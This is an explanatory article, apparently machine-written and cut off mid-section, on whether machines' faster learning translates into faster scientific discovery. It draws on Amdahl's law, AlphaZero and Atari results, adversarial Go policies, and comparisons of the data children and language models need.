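# Machine learning speed, human learning speed and the pace of discovery

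## The argument that faster learning means faster discovery

In machine learning, a program acquires a skill from data or practice instead of following rules written by a programmer. This method has produced programs that play board games, translate languages, predict the shapes of proteins and write software. Some of them reached their level of skill after hours or weeks of practice, while a person needs years. Many people conclude that if machines learn so much faster than people, they should also solve open problems much sooner, such as proving a conjecture or curing a disease. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) called it "a very widespread speculation" that advanced AI would think fast because computers are fast, and would therefore soon gain the kind of lead in science and technology that an older civilization has over a younger one.

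Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines do not tire.
2. Machines keep what they learn, and people can copy it from one machine to another.
3. Machines go through their training in a fraction of the time that a person needs.
4. Therefore machines will solve open problems sooner than people would.

Lines 1 to 3 are about machines, but line 4 is about problems, so the argument depends on two assumptions that its defenders often leave unstated. The first is that a skill learned quickly in training carries over to problems nobody has yet solved. The second is that learning and thinking take up most of the time between posing a problem and solving it.

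### Bostrom's speed superintelligence

The best-known form of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do whatever a human mind can do, only much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his passage on what such speeds would allow. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

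Bostrom's first reason for expecting such speeds is hardware. In an extract from the book, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he put the peak rate of a biological neuron at about 200 firings a second and the rate of a modern processor at about two billion ticks a second, which is ten million times faster. The same extract supports the claims about fatigue and copying. Brains tire after a few hours of work and decay after some decades, while microprocessors do neither (though an AI system can still lose track of earlier material on a long task). A new human being starts out helpless and without its parents' knowledge, whereas a program can run in as many exact copies as the hardware will hold. Bostrom wrote that a billion copies could pool their records every hour, so that each had whatever any of them had learned in the hour before,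 provided that they stored what they knew in a common format.

He also distinguished speed from two other ways in which a mind might surpass ours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people could not do at any speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, illustrates the difference with an internet search. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one. Copying a trained program therefore adds workers but does not by itself make any of them faster.

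### Why a faster switch is not a faster thought

The factor of ten million compares how often two components can switch. A thought takes many switchings in either a brain or a computer, and there is no reason to expect the same number in both. Because neurons are slow, anything a brain does in under a second can take at most about a hundred sequential steps, but billions of neurons can take part in each step. A processor runs far longer sequences of very small steps. Yudkowsky estimated that a 2013 processor could run about 10^14 programmable events in sequence in a day, more than the 10^12 statements that would fit into an unbroken human conversation lasting 150,000 years, but he added that each event is something as simple as a multiplication.

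Language models show how far apart the two ratios can be. A language model is a program that has learned to continue text, and it produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a short essay, estimates how fast a model does this on Nvidia's H100, then the newest chip for the purpose. The chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but its useful unit of work is multiplying two large tables of numbers, which takes at least 100 microseconds, or about 100,000 ticks, if it is to use the chip efficiently. A typical model needed about 200 of these multiplications in a row for each token, so it took 20 milliseconds per token and produced 50 tokens a second. In the discussion under the essay, one contributor converted this to roughly 20 words a second, compared with one word a second for a quick typist. The same contributor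 estimated the machine's lead at multiplying whole numbers to be ten billion times or more. The size of the advantage depends almost entirely on whether the task can be broken into simple, exact steps.

Output speeds have risen since, though not by orders of magnitude for ordinary services. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured about 91 tokens a second for one model on long tasks of about 139,000 tokens each. At that rate, the writing alone takes about 25 minutes. Waiting for software tools accounted for only about 12 percent of the total time.

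Different hardware could change these figures. An engineer who replied to the essay calculated that dedicated circuits for every connection in a model might run it a million times faster than a brain, but would need about 300,000 times more silicon. Others doubted this, since signals would have to cross a far larger machine and each layer of the model can't start until the one before has finished. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates conservatively that a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a human one, even if it took 1,000 transistor operations in series to do the work of one neural spike. This is an estimate of what physics permits on existing transistors, not of the speed of any system that people have built.

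Estimates for actual or expected systems are lower still. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a coming generation of AI that would take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, in millions of copies. For current systems, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports that agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete successfully, largely because they need fewer actions. In METR's earlier tests, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, agents often beat people on simple, low-budget tasks but fell behind as the tasks became harder and the budgets larger. A reasonable working figure for present systems is therefore a single- or double-digit multiple of human speed, and only on tasks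 they can do at all.

### Training, inference and four meanings of speed

Training sets a model's internal numbers, called weights, before anyone uses it. It is like the years a cook spends at school and in restaurant kitchens before she can run one of her own. Inference, which is running the trained model to produce answers, is like the cook making dinner from what she already knows. In-context learning, in which a model picks up a new rule or task from the text it is given without changing its weights, is like the cook following an unfamiliar recipe. But the cook will probably remember the recipe a week later, while the model will need the text again.

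The claim about copying applies to what a model learns in training, which is stored in its weights. What one copy learns in context reaches the others only if someone also gives them the text or trains the model further on it. The claim about fast training is limited too, because most of the skills machines have learned quickly are ones people already had. Solving an open problem requires either something new at inference or training aimed at that problem.

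The word "speed" can also refer to several quantities that may move in different directions. Suppose 5,000 computers run copies of one game-playing program for ten hours, and each computer plays 100 games an hour. The training takes ten hours of wall-clock time, but the program gains five million games of experience, which a person playing ten games a day would need almost 1,370 years to match. If that person reached the same level after ten years, she would have played 36,500 games. She would have taken longer than the program, but with much higher sample efficiency, since she would have needed only about 1/137 as many games to reach the same skill.

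Compute is a separate quantity, the number of calculations that training takes. If the games can run side by side, 10,000 computers finish in five hours what 5,000 finish in ten, with the same experience and the same compute. Wall-clock time therefore depends partly on budget, and a short training run may be due more to the number of machines than to the quality of the learning. The last quantity, the time to a solution, is the only one that line 4 of the argument concerns. It runs from the day somebody poses a problem to the day others can rely on the answer, so it includes devising the method, gathering data, failed attempts and checking, and the design work alone may take ten years for a program that trains in ten hours.

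Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that shows how easily different measures of speed can be confused. In April 2026 the company published a project in which AI agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a question in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of a measured performance gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Those hours equal more than a month of continuous work, summed over agents that worked in parallel. Ten agents working eighty hours each would produce the same total as a hundred working eight. The total excludes the time of the people who chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models at the scale the company deploys, so a usable solution was further off than the score suggests.

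### Amdahl's law

If a machine speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits the overall gain. In *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, evnm gives the example of a recipe with 15 minutes of chopping vegetables and 45 minutes of roasting. Ready-cut vegetables reduce the preparation to one minute, a fifteenfold improvement, but the total time falls by only 23 percent because the roasting still takes 45 minutes.

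The general rule bears the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Let p be the share of the original working time that somebody manages to speed up, and s the factor by which that share gets faster. The speed-up of the whole is then

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A machine might do its part of a ten-year research project 100 times faster (s = 100). If that part takes up 90% of the original time (p = 0.9), nine years shrink to about 33 days and one year remains, so the project is about 9.2 times faster. If p = 0.5, five years shrink to about 18 days but the other five remain, so the project is only about twice as fast. The speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large s is.

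| Share of the work sped up (p) | s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 99.0 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 91.0 | 909 | 1,000 |

The table shows that whether machines think a hundred or ten thousand times faster than people often matters less than it seems. If a tenth of the work is not sped up, thinking ten thousand times faster instead of a hundred raises the overall speedup only from 9.2 times to 10 times.

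Amdahl (1967) based his argument on the computers of his day rather than on a formula. About 40 percent of their instructions went into managing data, and these steps had to run one after another. He thought designers might halve this share but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. He therefore put the limit for machines with many processors at five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) recounts that processor clock rates levelled off from about 2004. Much of the growth in computing power since then has come from using more processors at once, so Amdahl's argument matters more now.

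Research also has steps that must happen in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they must find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. Two teams pursuing the same idea also achieve little more than one team would. Trammell grants that AI copies may be easier to coordinate than human colleagues, but even a large one-time gain in coordination would have a limit.

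Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed amount of work, which a defender of the speed argument can question. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to people working with AI, cites John Gustafson's 1988 reply that extra processors can be used to do more work in the same time. A thousand tireless assistants might therefore answer many more routine questions a year without bringing the hardest one any closer to an answer.

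The share of work that stays slow may also shrink. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI eventually speeds up AI research by a factor of 2,000. Its forecasters argued that a system with much better judgement about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of progress, even if running experiments took half of the researchers' time and became no faster. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that research consists of many different activities and that not every bottleneck can be avoided. By the formula, a speedup of 2,000 requires at least 99.95 percent of the original work to speed up or become unnecessary. Good judgement can certainly make some experiments unnecessary, but whether it can do so for nearly all of them remains an open question.

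The value of p differs from field to field. Yudkowsky contrasted mathematics, where researchers' thinking speed was almost the only limit, with particle physics and astronomy. He said that doubling the speed of every astronomer would mainly make them more frustrated about telescope time. He also argued that the slow share is small in most fields, because if a laboratory closes for the night, its researchers must limit its progress more than its instruments do. This argument covers only equipment that stands idle. A cell culture or a clinical trial continues overnight, and a researcher who never slept would still have to wait for it.

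### Two objections and eight cases

A skill that a machine learns quickly may not be general, which is why the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Experiments may also limit the pace of discovery, because they take time that thinking cannot replace, as the writer Kevin Kelly has argued. In a 2024 essay, Amodei rejected both the view that superior intelligence would transform everything at once and the view that it would add very little. He expected the effect to vary by task and field.

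Eight cases allow a more definite answer. The first is chess, Go and Atari games, where the machines practised fastest and the rules determine who wins. The second compares how much experience children and language models need to learn a language. The puzzles of the ARC-AGI-3 test show what happens when the task is unfamiliar, long tasks test the claim about fatigue, and the record of larger computers shows what additional compute has achieved. The last three cases are fields of discovery. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof as well as search for one. In research on protein structures and new medicines, a prediction may take minutes but a trial takes years. In AI research, the machines speed up part of the work of building their successors.

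## Chess, Go and Atari games learned from scratch

Board games provide the clearest evidence that a machine can learn faster than a person in elapsed time. In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess and learned only by playing against itself, a method called self-play. It had no human games to study and no preset values for the pieces. After four hours of training it played better than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion.

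### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network is a large formula with weights that training adjusts. It takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The search looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the following cycle.

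1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position to one that the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that new position. The search prefers moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far and that it has seldom tried.
2. The program counts how many simulations went to each move and picks one in proportion to those counts. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine who has won.
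3. The training adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move towards the search's counts, and its forecasts move towards the actual result.
4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

For every position, the training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's forecast, so the first term grows with the error of the forecast. The second term is smallest when p, the network's move probabilities, matches π, the share of simulations that each move received. The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large.

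If the network gives a knight move a probability of 10 percent, but the search looks further ahead and uses 60 percent of its simulations on that move, training raises the network's probability for it. If the network forecasts +0.5 and the game ends in a loss, the first term is (−1 − 0.5)², or 2.25. With a forecast of −0.8, it would be only 0.04.

The cycle works because looking ahead produces stronger play than the network's initial guesses alone, so the network always has slightly better play to imitate. As its guesses improve, the search that starts from them becomes stronger too. The results of the games keep both based on what actually wins.

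### A few hours and thousands of years

A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported the full training runs in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Five thousand of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, played the games, and another 16 adjusted the network. A person playing ten games a day, or 3,650 a year, would need about 12,000 years to play the 44 million chess games.

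| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 13 days |
| Time to overtake an earlier champion program | 4 hours | 30 hours |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 140 million |
| The same games at ten a day | 12,000 years | 38,000 years |
| The same training on one chip | 5 years | 178 years |

The Go figures grew between the 2017 and 2018 versions of the AlphaZero paper, while the chess figures stayed the same. The 2017 version gave 34 hours and 21 million games for Go, and Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, asked on a mailing list for Go programmers why the numbers had increased so much. The 2018 figure of 13 days on 5,000 chips comes to 1.56 million chip-hours, which is consistent with the roughly 1.5 million given in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026).

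AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. If its games accumulated evenly, it had played about 19 million by then, or some 5,200 years' worth. It could play so many because thousands of chips played at once. McAllester (2020) made a similar calculation in *AlphaZero Results* for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned Go in three days from 4.9 million games. He estimated its total thinking time at about eight years and concluded that roughly a thousand games must have been running in parallel. If games lasted 250 moves, the total would be nearer 15 years.

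StarCraft II, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time, required even more practice. DeepMind's program AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. It then practised against copies and earlier versions of itself for 44 days. DeepMind did not publish the total amount of play in those 44 days, but its training figures imply about 13,300 years. Twelve groups of machines each produced about 25,000 new steps a second, and each step covered about 0.37 seconds of the game, so together they played about 110,000 seconds of the game every second. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league, which human players reach in a small part of a lifetime.

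These programs learned much faster than people in elapsed time, but they needed far more practice to reach the same level. They also learned one game at a time. DeepMind used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights, so AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess did not help it learn Go.

Better methods have since reduced the computation needed. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) described KataGo, a Go program that used about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable programs. KataGo trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips and surpassed ELF OpenGo, a copy of AlphaZero's method that had trained for two weeks on thousands. A human programmer found all of the improvements in KataGo, some of which apply only to Go.

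AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It also won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. A program can play well with much less search if its network is well trained, or with a weaker network if it searches more. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told VentureBeat that a human grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions before a move, far fewer than AlphaZero does.

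### Atari in two hours

Some programs can learn games from far less experience than AlphaZero used. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that was allowed 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari video games. The program acts once every four frames, so this is a little under two hours of play per game. On average, it scored higher than the human players whose results serve as the standard comparison.

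EfficientZero V2's method resembles AlphaZero's, except that it must first learn how the game responds to its actions. AlphaZero could look ahead because its designers had given it the rules, but an Atari game supplies only pictures and points. In EfficientZero V2, one network compresses the picture into a short description of the situation. A second takes this description and a possible action, and predicts the next situation and the points that follow. The program can then search through predicted situations instead of real ones. Researchers call such a set of predictions a world model.

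The program also returns to earlier stretches of play and uses its improved model to re-estimate how good each situation was, so it can learn from the same moment several times. With a poor model, it would learn from wrong estimates, so early in training it relies on the points it has actually scored and uses the model's estimates later.

The two hours measure only experience of play, not the time the computer spent searching the model and adjusting the weights. AlphaZero saved time by playing enormous numbers of games on many chips. EfficientZero V2 instead reduces the experience it needs by computing more for each moment of play, which is worthwhile when data are scarce and computing is cheap.

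Results also differ widely between games, which the average does not show. Researchers usually convert Atari scores to a scale on which random play counts as 0 and the human score as 1. On this scale, EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and it beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games.

| Game | Human score | EfficientZero V2 | On the 0-to-1 human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
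| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Q*bert | 13,455 | 16,058 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 99.8 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, alone adds more than half a point to the mean. The program does best where points come often and quick reactions help. It fails almost completely in Private Eye and Freeway, where a player must do many things right before scoring. A beginner acting at random hardly ever scores in these games, so it has little to learn from. An earlier DeepMind program, Agent57, beat the human standard in all 57 games of a larger Atari set. It did so partly by adding a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it needed vastly more practice.

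### What human players already know

Unlike a network that starts from random weights, a person playing an unfamiliar video game already assumes that ladders are for climbing, spikes are dangerous and a key probably opens a door. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a small game in which a figure has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies and spikes, and redrew it in several ways without changing how it worked. They recruited a separate group of 120 people online to play each version.

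| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks replaced objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Decoy blocks also hid where the objects were | 7.7 minutes |
| No visual cues about objects at all | about 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died about 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and they wandered almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. Some players reported they could finish only by memorising the level.

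The researchers also tested a novelty-seeking learning program on a simpler game, because the full one was too hard for the programs of the time. People finished the simpler game in about 3,000 key presses, and in about 6,500 when unfamiliar textures replaced the pictures. The program took about four million in both cases, but nearly twice as many when things that worked alike no longer looked alike, probably because its network had a built-in tendency to treat similar images similarly.

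So part of the human advantage comes from years of earlier learning, and perhaps from evolution, which a count of minutes at the keyboard leaves out. But earlier knowledge of what objects look like explains only part of the gap. Losing it made people roughly eleven times slower in the full game, while the program still needed about 600 times as many inputs as people did after the change of textures. The players also kept some advantages, such as knowing that things fall down and that the left arrow moves a figure left. The 20-minute figure is imprecise because so many people dropped out.

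The correction makes much less difference for chess. Twenty years of growing up plus a grandmaster's ten or fifteen years of study is still a tiny fraction of 12,000 years of games. Comparisons between people and programs on Atari games depend much more on the prior knowledge each starts with.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. Dubey and colleagues made another simple game with a robot, a princess and several hidden rewards. Human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. An expert researcher's sense of what is worth trying usually saves time, but it may also lead her to miss a discovery.

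### What the programs discovered

Much of what AlphaZero found was already known. Silver and colleagues found that in its practice games it had independently discovered all twelve of the openings that people play most often. According to chess24, the position that appeared most often in its practice belonged to the Berlin Defence, which Vladimir Kramnik had prepared for his 2000 match with Garry Kasparov. But AlphaZero also gave up pieces for long-term advantages in ways that earlier programs, which evaluated positions by fixed rules, had not.

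Professional Go players looked for ideas in the unusual moves of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play rose after AlphaGo's success. Players also departed from known sequences more often, and their new moves were better than the new moves played before AlphaGo. Professionals had clearly learned something, but the researchers used a Go program to grade the moves, so some of the improvement could reflect players adopting moves that the program rates highly.

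Knowledge is harder to extract from a program when it isn't expressed in words. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that were absent from human games and selected positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others and then attempted new ones, and all four improved. Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, but the result suggests that at least some of the ideas were new and teachable. AlphaZero acquired its skill in nine hours in 2017, and people took about six years to turn part of it into lessons.

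The nine hours of training followed about 65 years of human research. Plaat traces the basic design of a chess program, a search combined with a way of scoring positions, to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The kind of search that AlphaZero uses dates from 2006, and the breakthrough in learning Atari games with neural networks came in 2013. Still, AlphaGo won at a time when experts thought such a victory was at least ten years away.

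AlphaZero also did not settle whether perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw. Most experts believe it does, but nobody has proved it. Beating every opponent would not prove it, because a proof has to cover every possible reply.

### How Go programs lose to weak strategies

A program trained only by playing itself may never meet a strategy that it does not use. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. The attacking program was not a strong Go player, but it won by leading KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

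The trick also worked against other leading Go programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help. A good human player would notice the threat. Millions of practice games had made KataGo excellent in the positions that arise between strong players, but it still could not reliably judge when a group of stones was safe.

The weakness has proved difficult to repair. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested several defences, including further training against the attacks and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all of them. The result was the same when the study appeared at a conference in 2025. Further training fixes particular weaknesses, but nobody has yet demonstrated a form of training that fixes them all.

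### Exact rules, free practice and a perfect checker

The properties of games made these results possible. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, so it could calculate exactly what position would follow any move. Its search through 800 lines of play was useful only because each line was accurate. EfficientZero V2 had to learn a model of its environment, but it could do so in a small, closed world where the same situations recur.

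Practising a game also requires almost nothing besides computing power. A lost game harms nobody, and thousands of games can run at once. Physical tasks are harder to practise on this scale. Wang, Liu and colleagues mention a program for a robot hand that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of many shapes. At one interaction a second, a single real hand would need more than three years of uninterrupted practice. Simulation can shorten this if someone builds a simulator that behaves enough like the physical world.

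Finally, the rules of a game determine who won, immediately and without dispute, so the program can correct itself after every game. Few open problems offer such quick and certain feedback. Even in Go, the feedback is limited. A win shows that KataGo beat one opponent in one game, but not that its way of playing is sound against every opponent, and the attackers exploited that gap.

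## Language learning in children and in language models

A chess program can generate its own practice games, but a language learner depends on what other people have said and written. The main question in comparing a child with a language model is therefore how many words each needs in order to learn.

Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that a child in talkative surroundings hears up to about a million words a month, and a child in quiet ones about 100,000. By the age of 20, the total is some 30 million words at the low end and about 400 million at the high end, for someone who has also read two or three books a week for much of her youth. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumed that people hear or read 2,000 words per waking hour, which gives about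 200 million by adulthood. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites another estimate, 350 million words by college age. Patel put the training text of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, though many companies keep the exact amounts secret.

| Person | Words | Ratio to 10 trillion tokens | Ratio to 100 trillion tokens |
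|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, little speech and no reading | 30 million | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
| Adult, Patel's estimate | 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| College age | 350 million | 29,000 | 290,000 |
| Age 20, keen reader | 400 million | 25,000 | 250,000 |

The table counts one word as one token. A word averages about 1.3 tokens, and correcting for this would lower every ratio by about a quarter, but the gap would still be a factor of tens of thousands at least. In 2023, Frank compared people with models trained on between half a trillion and a few trillion tokens and estimated the gap at three to five orders of magnitude. It has widened since then because training texts have grown while the amount of language children take in has not.

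A language model takes in words far faster than a person does. Suppose it trains for three months on 20 trillion tokens. Patel's adult has had 18 years, which is 72 times as long, but the model reads 100,000 times as much. At about 2.6 million tokens a second, it passes the adult's 18-year total in about 80 seconds. A person who heard or read 2,000 words an hour, sixteen hours a day, would need 1.7 million years to get through the same text.

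### What the gap might mean

Patel concludes that "humans are on a different scaling curve altogether", meaning that human skill grows with experience according to a different rule. He also doubts that AI has become much better at learning from little data in recent years. He thinks models have improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data.

This includes data that the models help to produce. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Patel sees this as a way to use computing power to produce good examples. It works only if the model succeeds at least sometimes, so companies also pay specialists to write example solutions and marking schemes. He thinks each skill takes at least hundreds of these specialists, even one as narrow as converting old documents into tidy Word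 files.

Epoch AI, a research institute, found that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can train on a closed model's answers but can't see the methods behind them, so Patel takes the short gap as evidence that data matters more than method. The inference is weak, because methods also spread when researchers publish them or change employers.

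Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, has since provided more direct evidence for a difference in learning by comparing how vocabulary grows with the amount of language a learner has met. Children's word learning speeds up with experience, while that of language models does not, even when they train on speech addressed to children. Learning words apparently makes children better at learning more words. This increasing efficiency could explain the gap, though the comparison doesn't show what causes it.

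Defenders of present methods reply that most such comparisons are unfair. A child is born with expectations shaped by evolution, sees and touches what people talk about, and has a brain with more connections than any current model has weights. She may also learn by imagining what would happen if she did something, which language models hardly do in training. If these differences explain the gap, engineers know roughly what to add, although most of the additions would require more computing.

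Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with both the defenders and the people who take the gap as a sign that human-level AI is far away. He thinks the brain uses a learning method nobody has found yet, and that a computer using it might need only one gaming graphics chip to reach human level. He bases this guess much more on his reading of neuroscience than on any count of words.

### What a child inherits and what she has already learned

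The human genome is too small to contain the weights of a leading language model, which take up terabytes. It has about three billion letters, and each is one of four, so it can be recorded with two bits per letter. That comes to 750 megabytes, less than the three gigabytes Patel allows for it, and only one or two percent of it codes for proteins. Evolution therefore can't have given children the equivalent of a model already trained on the internet.

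But a genome doesn't need to hold much knowledge to make learning faster. It could specify how the parts of the brain connect and what an infant pays attention to and finds rewarding, which might take little space. Frank mentions theories that infants start with a basic grasp of objects, agents and events. Patel himself accepts that evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning. The genome's small size is therefore evidence against a large store of inherited knowledge, but not against an inherited way of learning.

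Earlier learning matters too, as the redrawn video game in the previous section showed. It also helps machines. A trained language model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or unfamiliar software after reading the manual once.

This explains less of the difference in word counts than it seems to, because the 200 million words already include all the language a person has encountered since birth. The count leaves out only what she inherited and what she experienced outside language. Trained models also learn quickly only in context. Patel argues that to give a model a lasting new skill, companies still need large amounts of expert material and hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language. So the gap remains after a model's initial training, at least for lasting skills.

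### The other senses

A child who hears the word "zebra" is usually looking at a zebra or a picture of one, while a model trained only on text has to work out the meaning from other words. If sensory experience counts as data, the child may have more data than the model.

Whether a child or a language model takes in more data depends on the unit. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second. Both eyes together send perhaps twelve million bits of distinct information, since they see nearly the same scene. Over the roughly 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of twelve, that adds up to 2.4 × 10^15 bits. A model's training text of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, at an estimated four bits per token, which is a fifteenth as much. Patel counts in tokens instead and estimates that a person takes in tens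 to hundreds of billions of them by adulthood, including sensory input, which is still far fewer than the model gets.

Vision supplies nearly all of the sensory data in such estimates, yet people blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else. As Patel and Byrnes both argue, the volume of sensory data therefore can't be what makes people efficient learners, and this holds whatever unit the data is measured in. But blind children still hear, touch and move about among the things that people name, so the argument doesn't show that words alone would be enough for a child.

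Patel's argument from deafness is less convincing. He says deaf people who use sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully capable adults. But a deaf child of fluent signers may take in about as much language through sign as a hearing child does through speech. Frank's low estimate supports Patel's point better, since children who hear only 100,000 words a month can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

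Training on pictures as well as text has so far helped small language models little. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both beat the organisers' own models in the 2024 competition, and attributes this to current designs' difficulty in using visual information. Children may well benefit from what they see in ways that these models can't.

### Learning to drive

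Driving is the standard example of the gap outside language. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while the American company Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver. At 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million hours, or more than 300,000 times the teenager's practice.

The teenager has also spent sixteen years seeing, moving and judging distances. If all of her waking hours count, she has about 93,000 hours of experience, and Waymo has only about 70 times as much. Patel makes the same correction but still finds a gap of three to four orders of magnitude. A gap that large fits Tesla, whose customers have supervised its software for about ten billion miles of driving. Neither company's total measures training data, because many of those miles did nothing to improve the software, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles that its total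 leaves out. The companies are also trying to build cars that drive better than a new driver, since few people would accept a fleet that drove only as well as a sixteen-year-old.

Byrnes grants that the teenager's earlier life counts, and proposes a fairer test in which a general learning program spends the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours of driving lessons. He argues that if anyone had a program that could learn to drive this way, using it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

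Part of the difficulty may be the limited memory in the car. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, which is less than a thousandth of the number of connections in a human brain. A small network may need many more examples than a large one to reach the same reliability. This explains why companies collect so many miles of driving data for software that has to fit into a car. But it doesn't explain why no one has yet reported a program that passes Byrnes's test, which could take place in a data centre with as much memory as anyone wanted.

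### How much a larger brain could explain

A larger model generally needs less text to reach the same level of performance. Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, with a rough guess of 5 trillion weights in a leading model. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, which is uncertain, the brain is 20 times larger.

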